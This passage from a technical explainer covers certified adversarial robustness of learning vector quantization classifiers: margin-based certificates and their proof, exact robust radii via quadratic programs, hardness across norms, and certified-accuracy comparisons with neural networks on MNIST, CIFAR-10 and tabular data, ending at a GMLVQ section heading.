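Crammer and colleagues used the margin to bound how accurate an LVQ classifier will be on inputs it has never seen. Choose a margin θ below ½. With high probability over the choice of training data, accuracy on new data is at least the share of training examples that the classifier gets right with a margin of θ or more, minus a penalty. Apart from logarithmic factors, the penalty is √(8D/N), where N is the number of training examples and

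D = min(n + 1, 64R²/θ²) · 2kC · log(ek²)

Here n is the number of features, R is the maximum length allowed for a training input, k is the number of prototypes per class, C is the number of classes, and e is about 2.718.

The minimum in this formula means that a large margin can make up for a large number of features. Once n is big enough, adding more features no longer increases the penalty. Adding prototypes still increases it, which suggests that a few learned prototypes should do better on new data than a nearest-neighbour classifier that stores every training example.

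The bound is numerically very weak. MNIST has 784 features and 60,000 training images, so even with one prototype per digit, D is 15,700 and √(8D/N) is about 1.4. Subtracting that from any accuracy gives a negative number, so the bound guarantees nothing. Adding prototypes weakens the bound further, but in the 2019 tests by Saralajew and colleagues, using 128 prototypes per digit instead of one improved GLVQ's clean accuracy and raised its accuracy under ℓ2 attacks of size up to 1.5 from 49% to 68%.

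### Proof of the certificate

In 2019, the same team suspected that large margins explained why GLVQ resisted many attacks, but had no proof. The 2020 theorem supplied one, using the triangle inequality, ‖a + b‖ ≤ ‖a‖ + ‖b‖, which means that a detour is never shorter than the direct route.

Let x be an input that the classifier gets right, and let an attacker add δ to it.

1. The distance to w+ grows by at most the size of the change: ‖x + δ - w+‖ ≤ ‖x - w+‖ + ‖δ‖.
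2. The distance to any prototype w of another class shrinks by at most the same amount: ‖x + δ - w‖ ≥ ‖x - w‖ - ‖δ‖. Since w- is the closest of these prototypes, the right-hand side is at least ‖x - w-‖ - ‖δ‖.
3. The altered input is therefore still closer to w+ than to every prototype of another class if ‖x - w+‖ + ‖δ‖ < ‖x - w-‖ - ‖δ‖.
4. Rearranging gives ‖δ‖ < ½ (‖x - w-‖ - ‖x - w+‖), which is the condition ‖δ‖ < m(x).

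A different prototype of the correct class may now be the closest, but the label stays the same. The proof does not depend on how the attacker found δ, how many prototypes there are or how training placed them. It also covers GTLVQ, whose flat subspaces amount to infinitely many prototypes per class.

Steps 1 and 2 require unsquared distances, because squared distances do not satisfy the triangle inequality. On a line, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2. Using squared distances anyway produces false certificates. For the input (1, 0), the squared distances are 1 and 9, and half their difference is 4, although a change of 1 already reaches the border. GLVQ normally trains with squared distances, so computing its certificate requires taking the square roots first.

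The proof uses ‖δ‖ to bound how much the classifier's distances can change, so the attack must be measured in the same norm as those distances. A Euclidean classifier with a margin of 0.5 withstands every change of Euclidean length below 0.5. It may still fail against a change of ℓ∞ norm 0.1, which can have a Euclidean length of 2.8 on an MNIST image.

Saralajew and colleagues proved the theorem for any seminorm, a measure of length that can be zero for a nonzero change. The guarantee then covers only attacks that are small in that seminorm. For GMLVQ, these are changes δ for which ‖Ωδ‖ is small, and the team warned that such a classifier may still be fragile in the usual norms. Voráček and Hein later showed that the certificate holds for any symmetric distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, even if it doesn't come from a seminorm.

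### A bound, and often a loose one

Saralajew's team describes the bound as tight, meaning that at least one input attains it, so no larger general bound of the same form is possible. Their proof uses an input that coincides with a prototype. Its margin is half its distance to w-, and an attacker who moves it that far towards w- reaches the border at the midpoint. For most other inputs, the true robust radius is larger than the margin.

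With two prototypes and Euclidean distance, the margin equals the distance to the border multiplied by

‖w+ - w-‖ / (‖x - w+‖ + ‖x - w-‖)

For the input (1, 3) this factor is 4/7.40, or 0.54. It equals 1 only on the straight segment between the prototypes, and it is small when an input is far from both prototypes compared with the gap between them, as is common for images. A handwritten 4 can differ from its prototype in slant, thickness and position, all of which add to both distances without bringing the image closer to another digit.

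Even recent papers confuse the hypothesis margin with the distance to the decision boundary. Khan and colleagues (November 2026) give the right formula and correctly state that it is a lower bound. But elsewhere they describe the margin as the distance to the decision boundary, and in another place they give the certified radius as half that distance. The example contradicts both descriptions. The point (1, 3) is 1 away from the decision boundary, and half of that is 0.5, but its margin is 0.54. For (1, 0), the margin equals the whole distance.

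Treating certified accuracy as robust accuracy makes a classifier look weaker than it is. For example, the Euclidean GLVQ classifier has a certified accuracy of 34.4% on MNIST, but its exact robust accuracy is 67.1%. Saralajew and colleagues report in their supplement that a strong attack by Carlini and Wagner had already reduced its accuracy to 67.6% in the 2020 tests. The attack had therefore found almost every vulnerable image, and nearly all of the gap between 34.4% and 67.6% came from the certificate.

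### Why the training loss matters

A certificate is useful only if the margins are large, and this depends on the loss that training minimizes. A triplet loss compares an example with two other points, here w+ and w-, and falls when w+ comes closer or w- moves away. The simplest one is ‖x - w+‖ - ‖x - w-‖. This is the margin multiplied by -2, so lowering the loss enlarges the margin directly. A clipped version stops once the example is safe against changes up to a chosen size ε:

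max(0, ‖x - w+‖ - ‖x - w-‖ + 2ε)

It is zero when the margin is at least ε, so training can concentrate on the examples that still need protection.

Crammer and colleagues applied gradient descent to a loss that penalizes small margins and obtained almost the same update as LVQ1, one of Kohonen's early rules. Unlike LVQ1, their rule moves both w+ and w-, and the length of a step doesn't depend on how far away the example is.

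Saralajew and colleagues argue that the GLVQ loss also enlarges margins, even though it divides by the sum of the distances. This is a tendency that can fail for a single example. Suppose the distance to w+ falls from 3 to 1 and the distance to w- falls from 5 to 2. The GLVQ loss improves, whether or not the distances are squared, but the margin shrinks from 1 to 0.5. Voráček and Hein likewise note that, because of the division, this loss does not correspond directly to robust accuracy.

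The 2020 study compared the GLVQ loss on MNIST with three versions of the clipped loss, designed for ε = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The GLVQ loss gave the highest certified accuracy at almost every attack size. Certified accuracy also kept rising after clean accuracy had levelled off. Many practitioners stop training at that point to save time or avoid overfitting, which here would have left the model somewhat less robust.

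Robust soft LVQ (RSLVQ) uses another kind of loss. Its name dates from 2003, ten years before Szegedy's team described adversarial examples for neural networks, so "robust" does not refer to adversarial robustness. RSLVQ turns distances into probabilities. Each prototype w contributes exp(-‖x - w‖²), and the probability of a class is its prototypes' share of the total. Like most neural network classifiers, RSLVQ is trained by minimizing the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right class.

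Cross-entropy training does little to enlarge a margin once the probability of the correct class is near 1, and in a space with many features that happens while the margin is still small. Suppose an input is 10.00 from w+ and 10.49 from w-, and all other prototypes are much farther away. The squared distances are about 100 and 110, so RSLVQ gives the correct class a probability of 99.995%. The loss is almost zero and this example barely affects training any more, although the margin is only 0.24. For the same input, the GLVQ quantity μ is about -0.05, far from its minimum of -1, so GLVQ would keep moving w+ toward the input and w- away from it.

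On MNIST, RSLVQ had a clean accuracy of 98.3%, two points above the ℓ∞ version of GLVQ, but it classified no images correctly under ℓ∞ attacks of size up to 0.3. The certificate guaranteed GLVQ an accuracy of at least 79.4% under the same attacks.

This comparison exaggerates the effect of the loss function, because GLVQ measured distance with the ℓ∞ norm, which matches the attack, while RSLVQ used Euclidean distance. A GLVQ classifier with Euclidean distance kept only 10.5% accuracy under the same attacks, so a norm that doesn't match the attack can by itself cause most of the drop in accuracy.

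It is fairer to compare the two Euclidean classifiers. RSLVQ is more accurate on unaltered images, but GLVQ is much more robust. Under ℓ2 attacks of size up to 1.58, GLVQ kept 67.6% accuracy and RSLVQ 15.7%. Under ℓ∞ attacks of size up to 0.1, GLVQ kept 81.6% and RSLVQ 6.0%. GLVQ had twice as many prototypes, but that is unlikely to explain gaps of this size, so the training loss evidently matters a great deal for robustness.

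The theorem also gives no certificate for RSLVQ. RSLVQ adds up contributions from all prototypes instead of using only the nearest one, so it is not strictly a nearest prototype classifier.

### Certified accuracy and what it costs to compute

To find the certified robust accuracy for attacks up to size ε, one counts the test inputs that the classifier gets right with a margin above ε. The 2020 study did this for ℓ∞ changes up to 0.3 on MNIST and compared the result with published figures for other methods:

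| Classifier | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLVQ, ℓ∞ distance | 96.3% | 83.6% | 79.4% |
| Robust decision trees | 97.3% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Neural network, convex bounds | 85.1% | not reported | 56.9% |
| Neural network, interval bounds | 98.3% | 93.9% | 92.0% |

Both networks were trained to limit the effect of any allowed change, as measured by a computed bound. The interval-bounds method passes a range of possible values for each pixel through the network, layer by layer. Its certified figure comes from a slower, more exact check of the trained network. GLVQ clearly beat the network with convex bounds but lost to the other two methods. It did relatively worse against weaker attacks. At ε = 0.1, GLVQ's certified accuracy was 93.3%, below the 96.3% of another network trained with convex bounds.

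The gap between attack and certificate is only about four points here, against 33 for the Euclidean GLVQ classifier. This is probably because ℓ∞ distance depends only on the pixel with the largest difference, and the pixels that determine the distance to w+ are usually not the ones that determine the distance to w-. An attacker can change all of them at once without increasing the attack's ℓ∞ size, and so can increase the distance to w+ and reduce the distance to w- by nearly that full size. With Euclidean distance, this is possible only for inputs on the segment between the prototypes.

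The study also reported how many forward passes (runs of the classifier) are needed to certify one MNIST image against ℓ2 changes of up to 1.58.

| Classifier | Clean | Under attack | Certified | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLVQ | 95.8% | 67.6% | 34.4% | 1 |
| GTLVQ | 97.1% | 74.1% | 44.7% | 1 |
| Neural network, convex bounds | 88.1% | not reported | 44.5% | at least 749 |
| Neural network, stability training | 98.9% | about 90% | 69.0% | 100 |

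GTLVQ matched the certified accuracy of the network with convex bounds and had far better clean accuracy. The network with stability training did much better than both. It relies on randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote. If one class wins by a large enough majority, a statistical bound gives a radius within which the vote would stay the same. This certificate has a small chance of being wrong because it depends on random samples, whereas the hypothesis margin is computed without random sampling.

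The prototype models were less accurate on photographs. On CIFAR-10, GLVQ had a clean accuracy of 48.6% and a certified accuracy of 38.1% for ℓ2 changes up to 0.14. GTLVQ reached 59.5% and 44.0%. The best smoothed network in the comparison had about 82% and 73%, but it needed 100,100 forward passes per image, which took around 15 seconds. GLVQ could certify all 10,000 test images in the same time.

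The margin is so quick to compute because the classifier has already calculated both distances to classify the input. The certificate then takes only one subtraction and a halving, so developers can track certified accuracy throughout training, which would be impractical at 15 seconds per image. However, fast certification doesn't make up for a weak classifier, and speed was LVQ's main advantage on images in these tests.

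On data in tables, LVQ was more competitive. Saralajew and colleagues trained GLVQ with ℓ∞ distance on three such data sets with eight to ten features and compared it with four robust methods built from decision trees. These are the figures for GLVQ and for the method with the highest certified accuracy among the other four:

| Data | ε | GLVQ clean | GLVQ certified | Best tree method, certified |
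|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 100% | 92.7% | 93.4% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 74.7% | 68.2% | 69.5% |
| RNA sequences | 0.025 | 92.2% | 78.6% | 78.6% |

GLVQ needed only four to eight prototypes per class, so a person could look through all of them, while each competing model combined many trees. The differences in the first two rows are too small to mean much. On the breast cancer test set, the gap is one example out of 137. The researchers also trained GLVQ several times and kept the run with the highest certified accuracy, which probably inflates its results a little on small data sets.

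### Rejecting inputs that an attacker may have altered

Certified accuracy is measured on a test set with known labels. A classifier in use receives unlabeled inputs, some of which an attacker may already have altered. The margin helps here too if it is computed from the winner and the runner-up, which doesn't require knowing the correct class.

Suppose an attacker changes an input by at most ε and this changes the predicted class. Reversing the attack is also a change of at most ε that alters the predicted class, so by the theorem the attacked input has a margin of at most ε. A classifier that rejects every input with a margin of ε or less will therefore reject every successful attack within the threat model. Saralajew and colleagues call this perfect recall, where recall is the share of adversarial examples that a detector catches.

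Perfect recall applies only to attacks within the threat model. An accepted input can also be misclassified without any attack, because a classifier can assign the wrong class with a large margin.

The rule also rejects many harmless inputs. With the ℓ∞ version of GLVQ, it rejected about 20% of the unaltered MNIST test images at a threshold of 0.3 and about 6% at a threshold of 0.1. Someone has to handle the rejected images another way, so the rule suits tasks in which a wrong answer is much worse than a delay.

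Some of these rejections are useful because they catch misclassified images. The supplement shows the first ten images that the rule rejected at 0.1, and GLVQ had misclassified three of them. Of the seven it had classified correctly, three were 9s with 4 as the runner-up, a pair that people also confuse in careless handwriting.

A margin threshold also tends to reject unusual inputs. The fictitious patient with four blood markers has a margin of 0.18. If marker 3 were 13 instead of 3, the margin would fall to 0.04, although the distance to the border would still be 0.27. Relative similarity also tends to be low for unusual inputs, but only the margin guarantees a minimum attack size in a stated norm.

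An attacker who cannot cause a wrong answer may still be able to cause a rejection. A change of size ε can lower the margin by as much as ε, so only inputs that start with a margin above 2ε are sure to be accepted. At a threshold of 0.3, that means a margin above 0.6. But pixel values run from 0 to 1, so if the prototypes are valid images, no ℓ∞ distance exceeds 1 and no margin exceeds 0.5. At this threshold, the rule can therefore rule out successful attacks, but it cannot guarantee an answer for even one MNIST image under attack.

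## The exact robust radius, and certificates for other norms

The proof of the hypothesis margin uses only the triangle inequality, so it does not use the shape of the border between classes. With Euclidean distance, that border consists of flat pieces, and the distance from a point to a flat surface has a simple formula. Voráček and Hein used this geometry to compute exact robust radii for thousands of images and to certify a classifier against attacks in norms other than the one it uses to measure distance.

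### The distance to a flat border

Suppose an attacker adds δ to an input x. The squared distance to w+ becomes

‖x + δ - w+‖² = ‖x - w+‖² + 2⟨δ, x - w+⟩ + ‖δ‖²

Here ⟨a, b⟩ is the inner product, which multiplies two vectors feature by feature and adds up the results. The squared distance to w- expands in the same way. Subtracting one expansion from the other removes ‖δ‖², the only term that is not linear in δ. The altered input is therefore at least as close to w- as to w+ exactly when

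2⟨δ, w- - w+⟩ ≥ ‖x - w-‖² - ‖x - w+‖²

The points where the two sides are equal form a hyperplane, the midplane between the two prototypes. This is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three.

The smallest successful attack is the smallest δ that satisfies this condition. Hölder's inequality limits what a change of a given size can achieve: ⟨δ, v⟩ is at most ‖δ‖ · ‖v‖\*, where ‖v‖\* is the dual norm of v. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, and the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are duals of each other. Since some δ always reaches the limit, the robust radius for two prototypes is exactly

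r = (‖x - w-‖² - ‖x - w+‖²) / (2 ‖w- - w+‖\*)

For the input (1, 3), with w+ at (0, 0) and w- at (4, 0), the squared distances are 10 and 18 and the prototypes are 4 apart. The radius is therefore (18 − 10)/(2 × 4), or exactly 1, whereas the hypothesis margin was 0.54.

The norm of the attack enters only through the denominator. The fictitious patient with four blood markers has squared distances of 7 and 9, and the two prototypes differ by 3, 2, 0 and 1 on the four markers. This gives three radii for the same decision:

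| Norm of the attack | Dual norm of (3, 2, 0, 1) | Robust radius | Smallest successful change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 3 | 0.33 | Lower marker 1 by 0.33 |
| ℓ2 | 3.74 | 0.27 | Lower marker 1 by 0.21, marker 2 by 0.14 and marker 4 by 0.07 |
| ℓ∞ | 6 | 0.17 | Lower markers 1, 2 and 4 by 0.17 each |

An ℓ1 attacker does best to put the whole change into the marker where the prototypes differ most. The ℓ∞ norm measures only the largest change to any one marker, so an ℓ∞ attacker can change every marker by that amount without increasing the norm. The robust radius is therefore smallest in ℓ∞.

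### Several prototypes per class

With several prototypes per class, crossing one midplane may not change the predicted class. Suppose the example also has a second class A prototype at (4, 5). The shortest move to the old midplane takes (1, 3) to (2, 3). That point is 3.61 from the class B prototype but only 2.83 from the new class A prototype, so the classifier still predicts A. For the prediction to change, the input must be at least as close to the B prototype as to both A prototypes, which requires a first feature of at least 2 and a second feature of at most 2.5. The nearest such point is the corner (2, 2.5), so the exact ℓ2 radius is √(1² + 0.5²), about 1.12.

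In general, each prototype of the right class adds one linear condition, and the points that meet all the conditions form a polyhedron, a region with flat sides. Finding the nearest point of this polyhedron in the ℓ2 norm is a quadratic program, which minimizes a sum of squares under linear conditions. For ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks, it is a linear program, which minimizes a linear quantity instead. Each prototype of a wrong class requires its own program, and the robust radius is the smallest of the resulting distances.

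*Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) introduced this method for classifiers that store all their training examples. Moving the input straight toward an example of another class, which earlier work had assumed was the smallest attack, can require a much larger change than necessary. In the example with only two prototypes, an input at (1, 30) must move 10.05 toward the B prototype to cross the border, although the border is 1 away. Another option is to compute the whole Voronoi partition, but the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of features.

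The quadratic programs avoid both problems because algorithms can solve them in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Finding the smallest attack on common neural networks or ensembles of decision trees, however, is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

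Wang and colleagues also pointed out that a solver can stop early and still give a bound on the radius. Any point in the polyhedron is a successful attack, so it gives an upper bound. Each quadratic program also has a companion problem, called its dual, and any admissible solution of the dual gives a lower bound. The two bounds are equal when both problems are solved exactly.

### Avoiding most of the programs

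The MNIST classifier that Voráček and Hein trained has 400 prototypes for each of the ten digits. A naive calculation would therefore solve 3,600 programs for every image. Their algorithm first tries to do without them:

1. **Pairwise bounds.** Take w+ and use the formula to find the distance to the midplane between w+ and each wrong-class prototype. The smallest of these distances is a lower bound on the radius, because leaving out the other right-class prototypes can only make an attack easier. In the example with two A prototypes, the bound is 1.
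2. **Feasibility check.** Look at the point where the shortest move meets that midplane. If it is at least as close to the wrong-class prototype as to every right-class prototype, it is a real attack, the bound is exact and the algorithm stops. In the example, (2, 3) fails this check.
3. **First program.** Otherwise, solve the program for that wrong-class prototype. The answer is the size of a real attack and hence an upper bound, here 1.12.
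4. **Pruning.** Skip every other wrong-class prototype whose pairwise bound is no smaller than the upper bound. Solve the programs for the rest, and lower the upper bound whenever a smaller attack turns up. What remains at the end is the exact radius.

The pairwise bound is never smaller than the hypothesis margin, and the number of operations needed to compute each grows with the number of prototypes in the same way. A slower version also tries the other right-class prototypes in place of w+ and keeps the largest distance for each wrong-class prototype.

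The algorithm also takes account of the limits on pixel values, which Wang's team and Saralajew's team had left out. Suppose an image has two pixels, the first white and the second dark grey, so x = (1, 0.2), with w+ at (0.6, 0.6) and w- at (1, 1). Without limits, the smallest ℓ2 attack raises both pixels by 0.2, a length of 0.28. But the first pixel is already at its maximum, so the smallest valid attack raises only the second, by 0.4, and the true radius is 0.40. MNIST digits have large areas of pure black, which an attacker can brighten but not darken. Including the limits makes each pairwise bound slower to compute, so the algorithm first computes the bounds without them and refines only those small enough to affect the radius.

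These shortcuts remove nearly all the computation. For ℓ2 attacks on MNIST, the feasibility check alone settled 33% of the correctly classified images, and the rest required solving an average of 1.8 programs instead of 3,600. The check settled 44% of the images for ℓ1 attacks and 21% for ℓ∞ attacks.

Computing the exact radius took about half a second per image for ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, and 1.3 seconds for ℓ∞ attacks. Lower bounds for the entire test set took 33 seconds for ℓ2, 131 for ℓ∞ and 188 for ℓ1. A rougher calculation took under two seconds and certified 67% of the images against ℓ2 changes up to 1.58, compared with 73.0% for the exact calculation. The exact calculation is much slower than reading off the hypothesis margin, but for neural networks, exact calculations are feasible only when the networks are fairly small.

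### Robust accuracy on MNIST

This exact calculation raised the certified accuracy of the Euclidean GLVQ model of Saralajew and colleagues from 34.4% to 67.1% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. For Voráček and Hein's own classifier, the hypothesis margin averaged 0.39 over the test set, the pairwise bound 1.86, the pairwise bound with pixel limits 1.96, and the exact radius 1.99. Almost all of the gain comes from using the midplane instead of the triangle inequality. The gap between the margin and the pairwise bound is probably larger here than for GLVQ, because this classifier's training enlarged the pairwise bounds without regard to the margin.

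Training on the pairwise bound is practical because it is quick to compute. Training maximizes the average bound over the training images, with each image's contribution capped at a chosen radius R. Without the cap, a few images with very large bounds could offset many with small ones. A misclassified image contributes the negative of its distance to the correct side of the border, so it also influences the prototypes. Raising this average raises certified accuracy across attack sizes up to R, a direct connection that the GLVQ loss lacks. Training took a few hours on a laptop.

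The table compares the result with those of other classifiers as of 2022. It lists exact robust accuracies for the first three and certified ones for the networks.

| Classifier | Clean | ℓ2 up to 1.5 | ℓ2 up to 1.58 | ℓ2 up to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes trained on the pairwise bound | 97.3% | 75.5% | 73.0% | 56.1% |
| GLVQ | 95.8% | 69.7% | 67.1% | 53.5% |
| Nearest neighbour, all training images | 96.9% | 52.1% | 47.3% | 23.7% |
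| Network, global Lipschitz bound | 97.0% | not reported | 62.8% | not reported |
| Network, orthogonal layers | 98.1% | not reported | 61.0% | not reported |
| Network, convex bounds | 88.1% | not reported | 44.5% | not reported |
| Smoothed network, less noise | 98.7% | 81.8% | not reported | 0% |
| Smoothed network, more noise | 93.7% | 62.7% | not reported | 44.9% |

Learning the prototypes with the new method gives far more robustness than storing all the training images, with almost the same clean accuracy. The new method also beats GLVQ at every radius, though some of that lead may come from using more prototypes (4,000, compared with 2,560 for GLVQ).

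The comparison with networks is less clear. The prototypes had a higher certified accuracy than every network with a deterministic certificate, including those with a global Lipschitz bound, which limits how much the network can stretch the distance between any two inputs. But the comparison favours the prototypes, because their figure is exact and the networks' figures are lower bounds. The Lipschitz network classified 81.9% of the images correctly under attack, so its true robust accuracy lies between 62.8% and 81.9% and may well exceed the prototypes' 73.0%. Voráček and Hein also themselves trained the network with orthogonal layers, using an architecture meant for colour photographs, and they doubt that their adaptation to MNIST was the best possible.

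Randomized smoothing, whose certificates carry a small chance of error, beat the prototypes by six points at a radius of 1.5 when the network used less noise. That network also had higher clean accuracy, but it could certify nothing at a radius of 2. More noise made it possible to certify larger radii, but the network then did worse than the prototypes in every column.

These results did not carry over to photographs. On CIFAR-10, the new prototypes had a clean accuracy of 49.2%, against about 77% for the better certified networks. Voráček and Hein blamed the Euclidean distance between pixels, and turned to a perceptual distance computed by a neural network.

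### When the attacker uses another norm

A classifier that uses Euclidean distance may face an attacker whose changes are limited in the ℓ∞ norm. For this case, Saralajew and colleagues proposed converting the hypothesis margin m with Hölder's inequality. If no feature changes by more than s, the Euclidean length of the change is at most √n · s, where n is the number of features. The classifier therefore withstands every ℓ∞ change smaller than m/√n. It also withstands every ℓ1 change smaller than m, since the Euclidean length of a change never exceeds its ℓ1 norm.

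The ℓ∞ conversion is valid but very weak. It divides the margin by the square root of the number of pixels, which is 28 for MNIST's 784 pixels, so certifying an image against changes of up to 0.1 per pixel requires a margin of 2.8. Only 2.9% of the test images had a margin that large under the Euclidean GLVQ model, although the model's exact robust accuracy against the same attacks is 80.9%.

Part of this gap comes from the margin and part from the conversion. Dividing by 28 allows for an attacker who shifts all pixels equally and gets the full benefit of every shift. This is possible only if the two prototypes differ by the same amount on every pixel, but real prototypes differ a lot on some pixels and hardly on others. The hyperplane formula uses the actual difference between the prototypes. For Voráček and Hein's classifier, the average pairwise bound was 1.96 for ℓ2 attacks and 0.16 for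 ℓ∞ attacks, a ratio of about 12 instead of 28.

Since the formula covers all three norms, it can also certify a classifier against all three kinds of attack together. An image passes this joint test if no allowed change of any kind alters the decision. Voráček and Hein used limits from earlier work on a neural network that its developers had trained for this purpose:

| Classifier | Clean | ℓ1 up to 1 | ℓ2 up to 0.3 | ℓ∞ up to 0.1 | All three |
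|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes trained on the pairwise bound | 97.3% | 96.2% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 85.8% |
| GLVQ | 95.8% | 94.2% | 93.2% | 80.9% | 80.9% |
| Network trained for several norms | 97.0% | 79.2% | 89.6% | 87.6% | 79.2% |

The new prototypes scored clearly higher than the network in the joint test, reaching 85.8% without any training aimed at ℓ1 or ℓ∞ attacks, but the attack limits are very uneven. Changing every pixel by 0.1 gives a Euclidean length of 2.8, more than nine times the ℓ2 limit, so the ℓ∞ attack is by far the hardest. The prototypes' joint figure is the same as their ℓ∞ figure, and against ℓ∞ attacks alone the network was slightly better. The network's joint figure is lower because its proof for ℓ1 attacks is weak. Under actual attacks of all three kinds it kept 87.6%, so its true joint accuracy could be higher than that of the prototypes.

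In 2022 this network was the only other classifier known to have a joint certificate. Later work on networks includes the multi-norm training methods in *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (Jiang, Cheung and Singh, 2024).

### Combinations that are hard to certify

All of these exact results depend on using Euclidean distance to compare inputs with prototypes. Voráček and Hein analysed the other combinations of classifier and attack. In the table, "one pair" means one prototype of the right class and one of a wrong class.

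| Classifier's distance | ℓ1 attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | NP-hard, even for one pair | NP-hard, even for one pair | Polynomial time |
| ℓ2 | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| ℓ∞ | NP-hard, but quick for one pair | NP-hard, but quick for one pair | NP-hard, but quick for one pair |

A single feature shows the difficulty with ℓ1 distance. Suppose x has the value 0, w+ has 2.5 and w- has 3. Raising x from 0 to 2.5 brings it closer to both prototypes equally, so the attacker gains nothing. The next 0.5 moves x away from w+ and toward w-, which reduces the gap between the two distances by 1. Each feature therefore needs a certain amount of change to reduce the gap by a certain amount, and making most of that change achieves nothing. An attacker who can make only a limited total change has to find the best set of features to alter. This is the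 knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable items under a weight limit, which is NP-hard.

An ℓ∞ attacker faces no such choice, because changing one feature doesn't limit how far the others can change. Moving every feature as far toward w- as the limit allows is the best attack against every right-class prototype, so the pairwise bounds give the exact robust radius.

With ℓ∞ distance, the exact robust radius becomes hard to compute when there are several right-class prototypes. An input is far from a prototype in this norm if it is far on at least one feature. An attacker must move the input far enough from every right-class prototype, and can use a different feature for each. But these choices may conflict, for instance if moving away from one prototype requires a pixel to be white and moving away from another requires the same pixel to be black. Voráček and Hein proved that deciding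 whether all these requirements can be met at once is as hard as Boolean satisfiability, a standard NP-hard problem.

The same results apply to explanations, because the smallest attack on a decision is also its nearest counterfactual. In *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025) separately proved the same contrast for counterfactuals of nearest-neighbour classifiers. Finding the nearest counterfactual takes polynomial time when both distances are ℓ2 but is NP-hard when both are ℓ1, even with one stored example per class. *Efficient computation of counterfactual explanations of LVQ models* (2019) had already used convex and non-convex programs to find counterfactuals for several types of LVQ.

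NP-hardness describes the worst case, and real data may be easier. Barceló and colleagues used modern solvers to compute explanations in under two minutes for data sets with hundreds of features and thousands of examples, even for the NP-hard versions of the problem. In one example, with MNIST images reduced to pure black and white, the nearest counterfactual turned a 4 into a 9 by changing 13 of the 784 pixels.

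For ℓ∞ prototypes, the pairwise bounds are still quick to compute, so Voráček and Hein trained a classifier on those as well. These are its certified accuracies on MNIST under ℓ∞ attacks, alongside the best networks in their 2022 comparison:

| Classifier | Clean | ℓ∞ up to 0.3 | ℓ∞ up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ prototypes trained on the pairwise bound | 94.7% | 78.7% | 65.6% |
| GLVQ, ℓ∞ distance | 96.3% | 80.8% | 61.3% |
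| Network whose units compute ℓ∞ distances | 98.6% | 93.1% | not reported |
| Network, interval and linear bounds | 98.2% | 93.0% | 87.4% |

The new training helped only at the largest attack size, and both prototype classifiers were far behind the networks. Training on the pairwise bound probably helped so little because the bound was only slightly larger than the hypothesis margin. For the new ℓ∞ classifier, the hypothesis margin averaged 0.355 over the test set, and the pairwise bound averaged 0.356, or 0.362 with pixel limits.

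## Learned metrics: how a small Euclidean change becomes a large one

A classifier that uses Euclidean distance has an exact robust radius that a computer can find quickly. Generalized matrix LVQ (GMLVQ) multiplies all differences by its learned matrix Ω, so a tiny change in the original features can cause a large change in the distance that decides the class. In the 2019 attack tests, GMLVQ was by far the easiest LVQ model to fool.

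### How GMLVQ learns its distance

Schneider, Biehl and Hammer introduced GMLVQ in *Adaptive relevance matrices in learning vector quantization*. GMLVQ's unsquared distance, ‖Ω(x - w)‖, is the Euclidean distance between the transformed input Ωx and the transformed prototype Ωw. Ω can have as many rows as there are features, or fewer, in which case the transformed space has fewer dimensions than the data.

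Training reduces the usual GLVQ loss by adjusting Ω along with the prototypes. If d+ and d- are the squared learned distances from a training example x to w+ and w-, one step of gradient descent changes Ω like this:

Ω ← Ω - α f′(μ) · [d- · Ω(x - w+)(x - w+)ᵀ - d+ · Ω(x - w-)(x - w-)ᵀ] / (d+ + d-)²

The first term in the brackets shrinks Ω along the direction from w+ to x, which shortens the distance to the right class. The second stretches Ω along the direction from w- to x. The algorithm then rescales Ω so that its squared entries sum to 1. This fixes the overall scale, which doesn't affect the decisions.

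Suppose x is at (0, 0), w+ at (0, 1) and w- at (2, 0), and Ω initially gives both features a weight of 0.71. The example differs from w+ only in the second feature and from w- only in the first. With f(μ) = μ and α = 0.5, one step raises the first weight to 0.81 and lowers the second to 0.59, and μ falls from -0.60 to -0.77. If only Ω changes, the loss μ reaches its minimum of -1 when the second weight is zero, which removes the second feature from the distance.

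Real training sets contain many examples that differ from their prototypes in many ways, but Ω still tends to keep few directions. In *Stationarity of Matrix Relevance Learning Vector Quantization*, Biehl, Hammer and colleagues (2009) explain why for a simplified case. They add a learned matrix to LVQ1, hold the prototypes fixed, and assume that each example stays with the same prototype. An average training step then multiplies Ω by I - ηC, where I is the identity matrix and η is the step size. C is the average of (x - w)(x - w)ᵀ over the examples x assigned to the prototype w, with examples of a wrong class counted negatively.

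An eigenvector of C is a direction that C only rescales, by a factor λ called the eigenvalue. Each training step multiplies the part of Ω along that direction by 1 - ηλ. If η is 0.1 and two directions have eigenvalues of 1 and 3, the factors are 0.9 and 0.7. If both directions start with equal weight, after 20 steps the second has less than 1% of the weight of the first. Rescaling Ω keeps the total constant, so eventually only the direction with the smallest eigenvalue remains.

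This is roughly the direction in which examples of the right class vary least around their prototype. Relying on it can reduce overfitting, but it also means that a change too small to notice may exceed all the variation in that direction in the training data.

The proof does not cover moving prototypes or the GLVQ loss, but *Regularization in Matrix Relevance Learning* (Schneider, Bunte and colleagues, 2010) reports the same behaviour in GMLVQ. On artificial data with two features, one of the two directions vanished within ten passes through the training set. On medical records of 768 women, with eight features for predicting diabetes, GMLVQ also soon relied on a single direction. The collapse was weaker on data about six types of glass. It sometimes lowered accuracy even on the training examples, because the Ω that minimises the loss need not minimise the number of errors.

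### The same margin with a tenth of the protection

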